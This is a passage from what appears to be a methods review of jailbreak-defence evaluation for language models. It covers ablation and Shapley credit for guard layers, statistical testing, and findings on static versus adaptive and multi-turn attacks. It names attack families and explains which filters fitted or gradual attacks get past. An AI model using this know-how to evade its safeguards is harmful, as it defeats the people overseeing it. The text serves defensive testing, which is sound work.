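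They propose a second test, called substitution, in which the layer keeps running but the evaluator replaces its verdict with a constant. For the arbitrator, always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, and always answering "benign" changed 140 others. Its verdict could therefore affect at most 152 prompts. All 152 were attacks, so a perfect classifier there could do no better than always answering "malicious". A much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions in that position, but 1,015 in an earlier tier, where it influenced how prompts were routed.

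BARBICAN is an extreme case, because about 97% of the prompts that reached the arbitrator were attacks and the system rarely let it release anything. In a simulated cascade of public classifiers, where the second check received nearly equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, the two kinds of test gave closer figures, between 721 and 2,253 changed decisions. An evaluator cannot know which case applies without checking. For 16 of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, evaluators had measured contributions by removing or isolating components. Only one evaluation fully explained what happened to the removed layer's inputs, and none had tried a constant verdict.

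### Adding one layer, removing one, or testing them all

The design that needs the least compute adds each layer alone to the undefended model. In the example, A lowers ASR by 40 percentage points, B by 36 and C by 10. A developer with no added layers can use these figures to decide which one to install first. The figures cannot be shares of a total, because they add up to 86 points and the undefended ASR was only 60%.

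A leave-one-out design removes each layer in turn from the full system. Removing A raises the ASR from 11% to 20%, an increase of 9 points. Removing B raises it by 7 points, and removing C raises it by 1. Each figure measures how much protection a developer would lose by dropping that layer and keeping the rest. The three increases add up to 17 points, although the three layers together lower the ASR by 49.

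Leave-one-out figures are particularly misleading when layers duplicate each other. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes two components that do the same essential job when only one is needed. Each gets a value of zero because the other takes over when it is removed. A developer who removed both because of these zeros would lose the protection entirely. In the example, removing A would raise the value of B from 7 points to 30, because removing B as well would leave only C to do the work that A and B now share. Leave-one-out figures are therefore valid for only one removal, and the evaluator has to recalculate them after each change.

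Testing every combination avoids this problem but takes 2^n configurations for n layers. With three layers that is eight, all of which the two smaller designs already cover between them. With six layers, the two smaller designs cover 14 of the 64 combinations. The 15 defences that Luo and Han studied would allow 32,768, even ignoring order. They instead kept the best few configurations at each stage of the system and combined those. This made the study feasible, but they acknowledge that such a search could discard configurations that look weak alone but work well together.

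### Sharing out the credit

A full set of combinations lets the evaluator calculate Shapley averages, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Imagine installing the three layers one after another and crediting each with the points it removes when it arrives. There are six possible orders:

| Order of installation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 8 | 1 |
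| A, C, B | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 36 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 32 | 7 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 23.7 | 20.7 | 4.7 |

Every row adds up to 49 points, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. For n layers, the general formula for layer i is

Shapley average = sum over S of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [ASR(S) − ASR(S with i)]

where S is any set of the other layers, including the empty set, and s is the number of layers in it.

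The averages divide the credit for the whole reduction among the layers, which is useful for a summary but can be a poor guide to decisions. C's average of 4.7 points comes mostly from the two orders that install it first, and nobody plans to run C by itself. A developer deciding whether to drop C from the full system needs the 1-point figure.

Comparing the different measures can also show where layers overlap. *ModelLens* (2026), a study of tools for choosing between AI models, used this comparison to detect two inputs that carried overlapping information. In the example, A and B each contribute far more alone than in the full system, which indicates that they stop many of the same attacks.

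*llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some mathematical properties of Shapley values can fail when a language model gives a different output each time, and it lets users store and reuse results. The equivalent in an ablation is to use one measured ASR for each configuration throughout the table. If the evaluator measured A and B again for each order, the rows would no longer add up to the same total.

### Interaction

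Two layers interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For A and B without C:

interaction = 48 − 40 − 36 = −28 points

A negative interaction means the layers overlap. A positive one would mean they achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. This might happen if one layer rewrote prompts in a way that made attacks easier for the other to recognise. With C on, the interaction between A and B is −23 points, so C slightly changes how much they overlap.

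A large negative value is easy to misread as proof that one layer is redundant. Even independent layers have a negative interaction on this scale, because a layer cannot stop an attack that another has already stopped. Of the attacks that beat the undefended model, A lets through a third and B lets through 40%. If their misses were independent, the two together would have an ASR of

60% × 1/3 × 0.40 = 8%

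and an interaction of −24 points. Only the remaining 4 points, the gap between 8% and the measured 12%, come from A and B failing together more often than independent layers would.

### Fixing the test materials

An ablation should test every configuration with the same goals, query budget, judge and benign conversations. Luo and Han gave each attack the same budget against defended models as against undefended ones, between 5 and 80 queries depending on the type of attack. But they chose the attacks based on how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may have left out attacks aimed at particular defences.

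An inconsistent judge can score two configurations differently even when they gave the same answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated judge changed its yes-or-no verdict in 4.7% of repeated calls on the same prompt, even with its randomness setting at zero. They therefore ran the judge five times on each distinct response and applied the majority verdict wherever that response appeared.

The protected model also has to leave room for the layers to change its results. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 single-turn attacks when undefended, so no defence could have lowered their ASR. The same problem affects benign prompts. Undefended Llama 2 refused half of the benign prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main set, and it refused all of them with all seven layers added. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend checking for both problems beforehand by running the undefended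 model once on attacks and once on benign prompts. If one layer stops nearly everything, as a strong classifier did in their tests, the evaluator should also test the system without it, because otherwise every remaining layer will seem to add nothing.

The evaluator should also set thresholds and choose configurations on one portion of the goals and benign conversations, and leave the rest untouched until the final test. Near-copies have to go into the same portion. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that many of their 25,000 prompts closely resembled one another, and sorted them into 21,807 groups before splitting the data. If they had split the prompts individually, they would have set the thresholds partly on copies of test prompts.

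### Matched comparisons

Removing a layer lets more attacks through, but it also spares the benign users that only that layer blocked. Suppose the full system in the example blocks 0.30% of benign conversations, and A and B without C block 0.20%. Comparing only the ASRs, 11% with C and 12% without it, shows C's effect on attacks but omits the additional 0.10% of benign conversations that C blocks.

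A matched comparison gives both systems the same false-positive allowance. The evaluator lowers the thresholds of A and B until together they also block 0.30% of benign conversations, then repeats the attacks. If their ASR falls from 12% to 10%, the developer would do better to drop C and make A and B stricter. If it stays at 12%, C is a better use of the allowance, provided that the one-point difference is real. When layers are added one at a time, A tested alone should also be allowed to block 0.30%, since the developer would accept that rate from the whole system.

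Leaving the thresholds alone is right when nobody would have time to reset them. It shows what would happen if C crashed or attackers found a reliable way around it, and which layers the current system relies on. Resetting them suits design decisions, such as whether to buy, keep or replace a layer. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer, so researchers should state which one they are reporting and give the FPR of every configuration. Luo and Han's recommended combinations differ widely in FPR, so some of the differences in ASR may come from how readily each combination blocks.

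Many combinations of thresholds will use up the same FPR allowance, so the evaluator needs one rule for choosing among them in every configuration. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş set each classifier to the highest detection rate it could reach with an FPR of at most 5% on separate data. For a system of several layers, the equivalent rule is to keep the joint FPR within the limit and choose the thresholds that give the lowest ASR on the tuning attacks. Refusal training and prompt rewriting have no threshold, so the allowance has to go to the other layers. If no setting matches the FPR exactly, the evaluator can report the remaining gap.

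Setting every layer to the same FPR does not give the systems built from them equal FPRs, because layers block some of the same benign traffic. Thresholds also often transfer poorly to new data, so the evaluator has to measure each system's FPR again on the test data and report any mismatch.

### The undefended arm

An ablation needs an undefended arm, in which the same attack is run with the same budget against the model without the added layers. Without this arm, the evaluator could not tell whether a defence had raised the ASR. Pratap and colleagues found a higher ASR with a defence than without it in 11 of their 30 single-turn combinations of model and defence. The largest increase, from 24% to 38%, was on Microsoft's Phi-4 with a defence that answers several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote.

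The undefended arm has to use the same type of attack as the defended arm it is compared with. The same study tested a conversation monitor with multi-turn attacks, 42.1% of which succeeded. The undefended rate of 13.3% comes from single-message attacks, so comparing the two rates cannot establish whether the monitor helped, hurt or had no effect.

An ablation should include an arm with no defences, because the number of prompts a layer blocks doesn't show how many successful attacks it prevents. On Llama 2, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the probe hardly changed which attacks succeeded.

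### Rerunning the attack

Prompts developed against the undefended model are a static attack on every other configuration, so the evaluator should rerun the attack against each one.

Separate attacks introduce a different problem, because one search may find better prompts than another. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack succeeded on 15% of goals without added defences and on 50% with a layer that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, so the layer seemed to have more than tripled the ASR. To check, they gave both systems the same prompts, which had been developed against the defended model. These succeeded on 53% of goals with the layer and 42% without it. Most of the original gap had therefore come from a more effective search, and the true undefended ASR was evidently well above 15%.

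The evaluator should therefore rerun the attack against each configuration, to show what an adaptive attacker can achieve, and also exchange the prompts, to separate the effect of the layer from chance in the search. The increase on Phi-4 needs no such check, because Pratap and colleagues used prompts that nobody had adapted to any of the defences.

Each configuration also needs several runs. After two runs on Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's results seemed to confirm a finding from their main model, that the failures of any two layers were no more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack without defences. A third run removed the support for that conclusion, because the correlation between runs was 0.50 for the first pair but only 0.24 and 0.17 for the pairs that included the third. Setting the model to always choose its most probable word does not make the results fully repeatable.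 When they resent the same 700 prompts under that setting, 6.3% of the responses changed.

A control run can show whether the switches added for an ablation have themselves changed the system's behaviour. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş added switches to BARBICAN for turning off parts of it, and first ran it with every switch untouched. This run reproduced the earlier results on every prompt, so they could attribute later changes to the switches they used.

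### Logging every layer

A system normally stops checking a message as soon as one layer blocks it. For an ablation, the evaluator should let the message continue in an isolated copy of the system, so that the model writes its answer and every layer records a verdict. BARBICAN's test version recorded 51 items for each prompt, including each stage's score and verdict, and the final decision.

Suppose the evaluator in the example uses one fixed prompt for each goal. Without added layers, 120 prompts succeed. A complete log could show the following:

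| Layers that would have stopped the attack | Goals |
|---|---|
| A only | 18 |
| B only | 14 |
| C only | 2 |
| A and B | 46 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 10 |
| None | 22 |

All the earlier figures can be calculated from this log. A would have stopped 80 attacks, or 40 points, and was the only layer that would have stopped 18 of them, or 9 points. The Shapley average divides the credit for each attack equally among the layers that would have stopped it, which gives A 18 + 46/2 + 6/2 + 10/3 = 47.3 attacks, or 23.7 points.

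If the log recorded only the first layer to block each attack, it would show 80 blocks by A, 16 by B and 2 by C. B would appear to block a fifth as many attacks as A, although it would have blocked 72 by itself.

With a complete log, the evaluator can work out the results for all eight configurations from one run, and can do the same for benign conversations with almost no extra work. If a layer changes the text or the attacker adapts, however, the evaluator has to run each configuration separately.

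### Comparing the same goals

Because every configuration faces the same goals, the evaluator can compare results goal by goal. McNemar's test ignores the goals on which two configurations give the same result. It uses only b, the number of goals on which the attack succeeded without the layer but failed with it, and c, the number for which the reverse is true. If the layer makes no difference, each of these goals is equally likely to fall into either group. The exact two-sided p-value is

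p = 2 × [sum from k = max(b, c) to b + c of (b + c choose k)] / 2^(b + c)

with a maximum of 1.

Pairing can reveal a difference that is unclear from the separate rates. On their main model, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured an ASR of 74% without added defences and 65% with the voting layer, and the 95% intervals just overlapped. But 43 attempts succeeded only without the layer and 15 only with it, which gives p = 0.0003. The true p-value is probably somewhat larger, because they treated three runs on each of 100 goals as 300 independent observations.

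In the invented example, the difference between 12% and 11% is two goals out of 200. With fixed prompts, C stops two attacks that A and B miss and lets through none that they stop, so b = 2, c = 0 and p = 0.5. With a fresh attack on each configuration, chance would probably change some outcomes in both directions. If b were 10 and c were 8, p would be 0.81, and the 95% interval for C's contribution would run from about −3 to +5 percentage points.

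The evaluator therefore cannot conclude either that C helps or that it does not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point contribution, the evaluator would need about 800 goals if C never made an attack easier, and about 7,000 if results changed in both directions as often as in the example with 10 changes one way and 8 the other.

An ablation also provides weaker evidence when many of its prompts have similar goals. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed BARBICAN's memory of stored patterns, 258 decisions became wrong and 206 became right (p = 0.018). When they repeated the test on groups of near-identical prompts, p rose to 0.09.

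### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight configurations allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If no layer made any difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 76% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons.

Suppose that removing B from the full system gives b = 20 and c = 6, so that p = 0.009. B's contribution is significant if the evaluator planned only three comparisons, one for each layer, because the limit is then 0.017. If the evaluator instead looked through all 28 pairs for interesting differences, the limit drops to 0.0018 and the same result is not significant. Because the limit depends on the number of comparisons, the evaluator has to list the planned ones before running the test.

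Alotaibi and Ahmed combined their three repeated runs into one test because testing each run separately and reporting the smallest p-value would have roughly tripled the rate of false findings.

The increase in attack success on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% shows how much these choices matter. Pratap and colleagues report p ≈ 0.03 for it, and state that their tests are unpaired and uncorrected. Correcting for the 30 combinations would lower the significance threshold to 0.0017. A paired test could have given p = 0.0001 if the defence had only turned failed attacks into successes, or about 0.08 if it had turned 34 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures. Without counts of the prompts that changed in each direction, the increase is a good reason to test the defence again on Phi-4, but it does not establish that the defence makes the model less safe.

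## What controlled ablations with single-turn attacks found

Luo and Han designed *CASCADE* to find out which defences work well together. The study covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, too many to test in every combination, so they narrowed the options in four steps.

Luo and Han first tested the attacks on six models, ranging from Vicuna to Claude Sonnet 4. They tried each attack on 100 harmful goals and counted a goal as a success if any attempt within the query budget worked. The budget was 5 queries per goal for simple templates, 15 for strings optimised on other models, 36 for templates that disguise the request, and 80 for prompts written by another language model. They kept five attacks. They dropped every attack that relied on a fictional persona, because on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 these did worse than asking directly.

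Plain requests worked surprisingly well on weaker models. Vicuna complied on 98% of goals when given 80 plain requests per goal, compared with 91% for the best attack with the same budget. On GPT-4o, plain requests succeeded on 11% of goals and that attack on 87%. The attack's 91% success rate on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that the attack itself had any effect.

The second step tested how much the defences degraded answers to ordinary instructions. Luo and Han measured utility as the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. They kept the four best configurations of each size at each stage of the system. They considered rejecting any configuration that lost more than 10% of its utility, but decided a fixed limit would be hard to justify for a relative score.

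In the third step, they ran the surviving defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Both models are old, but without defences their ASRs were 91% to 100%, which left plenty of room to measure a defence's effect. The fourth step combined the preferred defences from different stages and repeated the tests.

### What each layer added

The study's main measure is the percentage by which a defence cuts each attack's ASR, averaged over the five attacks and two models. Single input guards (classifiers that read the prompt) cut it by 19.2% to 79.9%, and single output guards (which read the prompt and the response) by 15.8% to 70.8%. Adding safety text to the prompt achieved only 2.1% to 18.1%. Combinations did much better:

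| Defences | Average cut in ASR | Change in utility | Size of defences (billion parameters) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input pair: Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% | 20.1 | 0.23 s |
| Light input pair: Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 | −0.02 s |
| All three of these input guards | 94.2% | −9.9% | 27.1 | 0.27 s |
| Output pair: Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% | 15.0 | 0.13 s |
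| Input pair and output pair | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 | 0.48 s |
| Input pair, safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 | 2.16 s |
| Light input pair, safety reminder and three output guards | 98.2% | −14.3% | 30.1 | 1.97 s |

Luo and Han recommend the 97.4% system for security because the 98.2% system loses considerably more utility. They recommend using the input and output pairs together when answer quality matters most, and the light input pair when memory is limited.

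Adding WildGuard as a third input guard raised the input pair's figure from 82.3% to 94.2%, almost as much as adding two output guards, which raised it to 94.6%. The 94.6% therefore doesn't show that a system needs guards at both ends. However, adding the output guards reduced utility less than adding WildGuard did. The input and output pairs reduced utility by 7.0% and 7.4% separately but only 7.8% together, presumably because they blocked many of the same harmless instructions.

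The 97.4% system adds two things to the input and output pairs: a reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly, and GuardReasoner, an output guard that reasons before giving a verdict. The reminder alone raised the cut from 94.6% to 96.7%, and GuardReasoner alone raised it to 95.9%. GuardReasoner added about two seconds to each answer, while the reminder made answers faster, probably by shortening them. Adding the reminder to the output pair without any input guards left the average unchanged at 83.7%. Either the reminder's effect depended on what else was in the system, or it was small enough for chance to hide.

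The averages also don't show which attacks each layer stopped. A perplexity filter cut ASR by an average of 19.2%. It almost eliminated one of the attacks that use optimised strings, cutting its ASR from 93% to 1% on Vicuna and from 94% to 2% on GPT-3.5, but had no effect on the other four attacks.

The input and output pairs had different weaknesses too. Each cell in this table gives the figure for Vicuna first, then GPT-3.5. The last column shows the ASR expected if the two pairs' misses were independent for each attack.

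| Attack | Input pair | Output pair | Both pairs | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string (Adaptive) | 0%, 0% | 4%, 3% | 3%, 3% | 0%, 0% |
| Optimised strings (DSN) | 16%, 14% | 7%, 11% | 0%, 0% | 1.2%, 1.6% |
| Simple template (Refusal) | 0%, 0% | 2%, 2% | 2%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Disguised request (SeqBreak) | 19%, 21% | 56%, 55% | 20%, 16% | 10.6%, 11.6% |
| Prompts written by a model (ReNeLLM) | 48%, 50% | 11%, 9% | 4%, 4% | 5.8%, 4.7% |

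When another model wrote the prompts, the input pair missed about half the goals, but the output pair caught most of those. For disguised requests, the input pair caught most of what the output pair missed. Complementary weaknesses like these make layers worth combining, but they don't show in the two averages, 82.3% and 83.7%.

These results also depend on the query budget. On Vicuna, the disguised-request attack succeeded against the output pair for 13.75% of goals after a single pass through its three templates, and for 56% after the full 36 queries.

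### How close the layers came to independence

The input pair alone left 17.7% of the original ASR, and the output pair alone left 16.3%. If the two pairs worked independently, using both would have left about 2.9%, the product of those figures. Together they actually cut the ASR by 94.6%, leaving 5.4%, nearly twice as much as predicted.

This comparison is only a rough guide because it multiplies averages taken over very different attacks. Multiplying separately for each attack and then averaging the results gives a predicted cut of 96.3%, which narrows the gap by about a third.

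Another part of the gap comes from results that the layers could not have caused. Under the Adaptive and Refusal attacks, the input pair alone stopped every goal, but one to three goals per hundred succeeded when the output pair was added. A guard that only blocks cannot make a failed attack succeed, so something else must have differed between the runs. Setting those successes to zero raises the measured cut to 95.5%, less than a percentage point below the prediction. The rest of the gap comes from the disguised requests, where the two pairs failed together more often than independent layers would. Against model-written prompts, the two pairs did slightly better than independence predicts.

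Even the attack-by-attack calculation is rough, because it multiplies success rates measured over a whole budget of attempts. An attacker might get past the input pair on the third attempt and the output pair on the twentieth, but when the two are combined, a single attempt has to get past both. Layers that were independent on every attempt would therefore do better than 96.3%. Two pairs stop more attacks than one, but these results aren't enough to determine precisely how correlated their misses are.

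### Newer models and the cost to benign users

Luo and Han then tried their three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 goals, few of which had appeared in the earlier tests. They also measured the FPR on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, so each false positive adds 0.4 percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-5.4-mini and the second is for Gemini.

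| Defences | Average cut in ASR | Change in utility | XSTest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light input pair | 90.4%, 84.8% | −6.3%, −10.1% | 1.2%, 1.2% |
| Input pair and output pair | 92.3%, 96.1% | −1.9%, −2.5% | 8.0%, 7.2% |
| Input pair, safety reminder and three output guards | 100.0%, 96.3% | +1.4%, −0.5% | 7.6%, 8.0% |

The defence combinations still worked on models they had not been chosen for. But the average relative reduction in attack success is a poor summary for GPT-5.4-mini, because some attacks hardly worked even without defences. One succeeded on only 4 of the 200 goals, so a single success against a defended system is a quarter of that attack's baseline and lowers the average over five attacks by five percentage points.

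Without defences, the five attacks succeeded 281 times in total on GPT-5.4-mini. They succeeded 44 times against the light input pair, a cut of 84%, and 3 times against the input and output pairs together, a cut of 99%. These totals show the difference between the two systems more clearly than the published averages of 90.4% and 92.3%, which make them look almost equal.

The two measures of the effect on benign users also rank the systems differently. The light input pair did best of the three on XSTest, blocking 3 prompts where the others blocked 18 to 20. The difference between 7.6% and 8.0% is a single prompt, too small to be meaningful. On AlpacaEval, the light pair did worst, with a 10.1% loss of utility on Gemini. Its guards can only block, so this loss suggests that they rejected far more than 1.2% of ordinary instructions, though Luo and Han do not report that rate. A developer could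 reasonably choose either the light pair or one of the larger systems, depending on which benign prompts were tested.

Luo and Han did not adjust thresholds to equalise the FPR across configurations. They used the guards' ordinary verdicts and selected configurations by utility rank. On Gemini, moving from the light pair to the input and output pairs increased the reduction in ASR from 84.8% to 96.1%, but also increased the number of blocked XSTest prompts from 3 to 18. A stricter light pair might have achieved some of this improvement.

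Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing defences stage by stage has drawbacks, and that they left out the strongest proprietary models, on which pilot attacks almost never succeeded. They turned reasoning off in the models they did test. Their results are therefore useful for protecting small and mid-range models, but provide little evidence of how much the same guards would add to a frontier model. None of the five attacks was developed against the defences in the study.

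### When a defence seems to help the attacker

Pratap and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Besides a conversation monitor, which they tested only on multi-turn attacks, they tried five defences that work on the prompt:

| Defence | Method | Mean ASR | Models with a higher ASR than undefended |
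|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% | |
| Erase-and-Check | Checks shortened copies of the prompt and blocks if any is flagged | 13.2% | 3 of 6 |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks statistically unusual text | 11.5% | 2 of 6 |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in several copies and takes a majority vote | 15.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides some words, has the model restore them, and takes a vote | 10.7% | 1 of 6 |
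| Semantic smoothing | Rephrases the prompt several times and takes a vote | 16.0% | 3 of 6 |

None of the five defences made much difference on average. The averages combine four models that refused every prompt when undefended with two that did not, Microsoft's Phi-4 at 24% and IBM's Granite 4.1 at 56%. A change of two or three points in the mean could easily be due to chance.

Most of these defences were designed for machine-optimised strings, but the prompts in this test were fluent English. Their perplexity scores never exceeded any of the five thresholds the researchers tried. This agrees with *CASCADE*, where the perplexity filter also stopped only one kind of attack. These results are no reason to doubt input guards in general, because the trained classifiers in *CASCADE* did far better and Pratap and colleagues did not test a trained classifier as a separate layer.

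Their more alarming claim is that defences sometimes make models less safe. Five of the 11 increases in attack success across their 30 combinations of model and defence involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which are supposed only to block prompts. If such a filter lets a prompt through, the model receives the same input it would have received without the filter, so the filter cannot cause a jailbreak.

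These five increases therefore help show how noisy the experiment was. Four are between 1 and 5 percentage points, about as much as could result if a model answered differently on a second run or a judge made a few mistakes. *CASCADE* contains similar cases, including a rise from 91% to 94% behind a filter that only blocks.

The fifth increase, from an ASR of 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with Erase-and-Check, is too large to attribute to chance. If both runs had the same true success rate, a difference this large between two sets of 100 prompts would occur less than once in a thousand tests, and it remains significant after correcting for 30 comparisons. The most likely explanation is some other difference between the runs, perhaps in the settings, the judging or the filter's implementation. Because a blocking filter appeared to raise the ASR by 11 points, the experiment cannot establish that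 SmoothLLM caused the 14-point rise on Phi-4.

The three defences that alter the prompt could still make a model more vulnerable, because it might refuse a request in its original wording but answer a garbled or rephrased version. All three raised the ASR on Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, 36% and 32%. These increases are not independent, because each is measured against the same undefended run of 100 prompts. If the ASR in that run was low by chance, all three defences would look harmful.

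Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a better test on Llama 2, using identical prompts with and without a voting layer based on SmoothLLM. Of 100 prompts developed against the layer, 23 succeeded only with it and 12 only without it (p = 0.09). On Vicuna, prompts developed against the undefended model succeeded 76% of the time without the layer and 54% with it. Rewriting could plausibly do harm on some models, but neither study has proved that it does.

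The largest change that Pratap and colleagues measured was on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing cut the ASR from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001). The calculation leaves out runs that ended in errors, which were 43 of 600 across all models. The same defence raised the ASR on Phi-4 by 12 points. Because the average of 10.7% describes neither result, a developer would need to test the defence on the model they intend to protect.

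### Fixed attacks and attacks fitted to the defence

Both studies rank defences by how they perform against attacks that nobody had adapted to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed show how badly such a ranking can mislead. They attacked each layer around Vicuna with one fixed, precomputed string and then with prompts optimised against that particular layer:

| Layer | ASR with fixed string | ASR with fitted prompts |
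|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 32% | 74% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 72% |
| Strong classifier | 0% | 3% |
| Voting over altered copies | 5% | 65% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 13% | 75% |
| Activation probe | 29% | 73% |

The fitted prompts also work better on the undefended model, so the right baseline for each layer is the top row of its own column. The perplexity filter ties with the strong classifier for first place against the fixed string, but against fitted prompts it performs almost the same as no defence, while the classifier still stops nearly everything. A developer who looked only at the first column might well choose the filter, because it costs less to run.

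Fitted attacks can also remove the benefit of combining layers. In *CASCADE*, two input guards cut ASR by 54.0% and 70.1% separately and by 82.3% together. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of layers directly, no pair had a lower ASR than its stronger layer alone. These layers were weak, so the result may not apply to pairs of good classifiers.

Other studies have found the same gap between fixed attacks and attacks fitted to the defence. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, report that ASR against their own layered pipeline rose from 0% with conventional attacks to 71% with a fitted one, even though they allowed the defences a generous false positive rate of 15%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, overcame 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of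 the time, although the papers introducing these defences had mostly reported ASRs near zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the same gap on frontier models, where static campaigns of 50,000 attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time and adaptive attacks did decisively better.

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence of security. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, report an ASR of zero for a layered system tested on 1,456 malicious prompts. Before they added their main text classifier, the other layers let 719 prompts through, but only 15 succeeded, because the model refused or otherwise failed to comply with the rest. The classifier blocked hundreds more prompts but prevented only those 15 successes. It also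 seems to have wrongly blocked about 13% of benign prompts. The paper describes false positives as rare, but it treats "benign" as the positive class, so its false positives are malicious prompts classified as benign. The share of benign prompts blocked follows from the reported sensitivity of 87%.

Static tests are better for ruling out defences than for choosing among those that pass. A layer that fails against publicly known prompts will not stop an attacker who can use and improve on those prompts. But the strong classifier and the perplexity filter can both pass, so a developer cannot tell them apart from static results alone. *CASCADE*'s ranking is therefore most useful as a shortlist of combinations for adaptive testing.

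Static attacks can also make a useful layer look redundant. In *CASCADE*, the pair of input guards stopped two of the five attacks completely, so the output guards could not reduce the success of those attacks any further. If an attacker later got past the input guards, the output guards might be the only remaining defence, but the static test would not have measured their value in that case.

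## Testing multi-turn and gradual attacks

A model that refuses every harmful request sent as a single message may still give harmful help over several. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single-message attacks, but 75.7% of attacks spread over four messages succeeded against it, even with a conversation monitor running. Three other models also refused every single-message attack, and the four-message attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time against Qwen 3.6, 21.0% against Gemma 4 and 5.0% against OLMo 3.1. The single-message test therefore could not have shown a developer that DeepSeek-R1 was far more vulnerable than the rest to attacks spread over several messages.

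Single-turn results don't carry over because each message in a gradual attack may be one that an ordinary user could send. The evidence of harmful intent lies in the sequence. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* expresses this as a formal condition. Let m(t) be the score of message t by itself and c(t) the score of the conversation up to that point. For a conversation that breaks the developer's policy as a whole, the condition is

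max over t of m(t) < message threshold, and max over t of c(t) ≥ conversation threshold

If one message in an attack is openly harmful, a message classifier can catch it, and the attack is multi-turn in form only.

### Measures for whole conversations

The conversation-level ASR is the share of harmful goals for which the attacker gets harmful help at any point before the defences end the conversation. The judge has to read every answer, because a model may refuse the final request after providing the useful parts in earlier answers.

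When a monitor detects an attack matters as much as whether it does. Suppose the answer to message h is the first to give harmful help, and the monitor raises its alarm at message a. If the monitor can hold back an answer, the alarm is in time when a ≤ h. If it can act only after the answer has been sent, the alarm is in time only when a < h. A monitor that eventually catches 95% of attacks, but only 40% at or before the harmful turn, may be useful for identifying accounts to close, but it prevents the first harmful answer in at most 40% of attacks.

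Detection delay is the number of messages between the start of the attack and the alarm. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* treats the alarm time as infinite for attacks that the monitor never detects. An average has to exclude those attacks, so a monitor that catches only the most obvious attacks can have a short average delay. The starting point also needs a clear definition. *Stateful Guardrails* reports an average warning of 1.83 turns for one detector, but defines this as turns before the end of the conversation in one place and turns before the labelled start of the attack in another.

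A multi-turn attacker also has several kinds of budget. The turn budget limits the length of one conversation. Within that conversation, the attacker may retry a refused message in different words, or backtrack by deleting the refused exchange and continuing from an earlier point. The attacker may also restart by abandoning the conversation and opening a new one. Suppose an attack succeeds with a final transcript of six attacker messages, after four backtracks and two abandoned conversations of five messages each. The evaluator should count all 6 + 4 + 10 = 20 queries. A monitor under test should also receive the deleted messages if the real service would have logged them, because the refusals are some of the best evidence of an attack.

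Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much these choices matter. They ran five published attacks on 159 harmful goals, first with the attacks' original settings and up to 50 queries, then with at most ten queries, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter test that required three judges to agree. These are the ASRs on GPT-4o:

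| Attack | 50 queries, own judge | 10 queries, own judge | 50 queries, three judges | 10 queries, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker loses more than half its ASR when it can no longer restart with a new approach, and Foot-In-The-Door loses most of its ASR when the judge changes. Part of Foot-In-The-Door's loss may be unfair to the attack, because an attack that stops as soon as a lenient judge reports success misses later turns in which it might have satisfied a stricter one. Crescendo's small gains with fewer queries presumably come from chance or other differences in the settings, and they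 suggest that gaps of about five percentage points mean little here.

### Several turns or several tries

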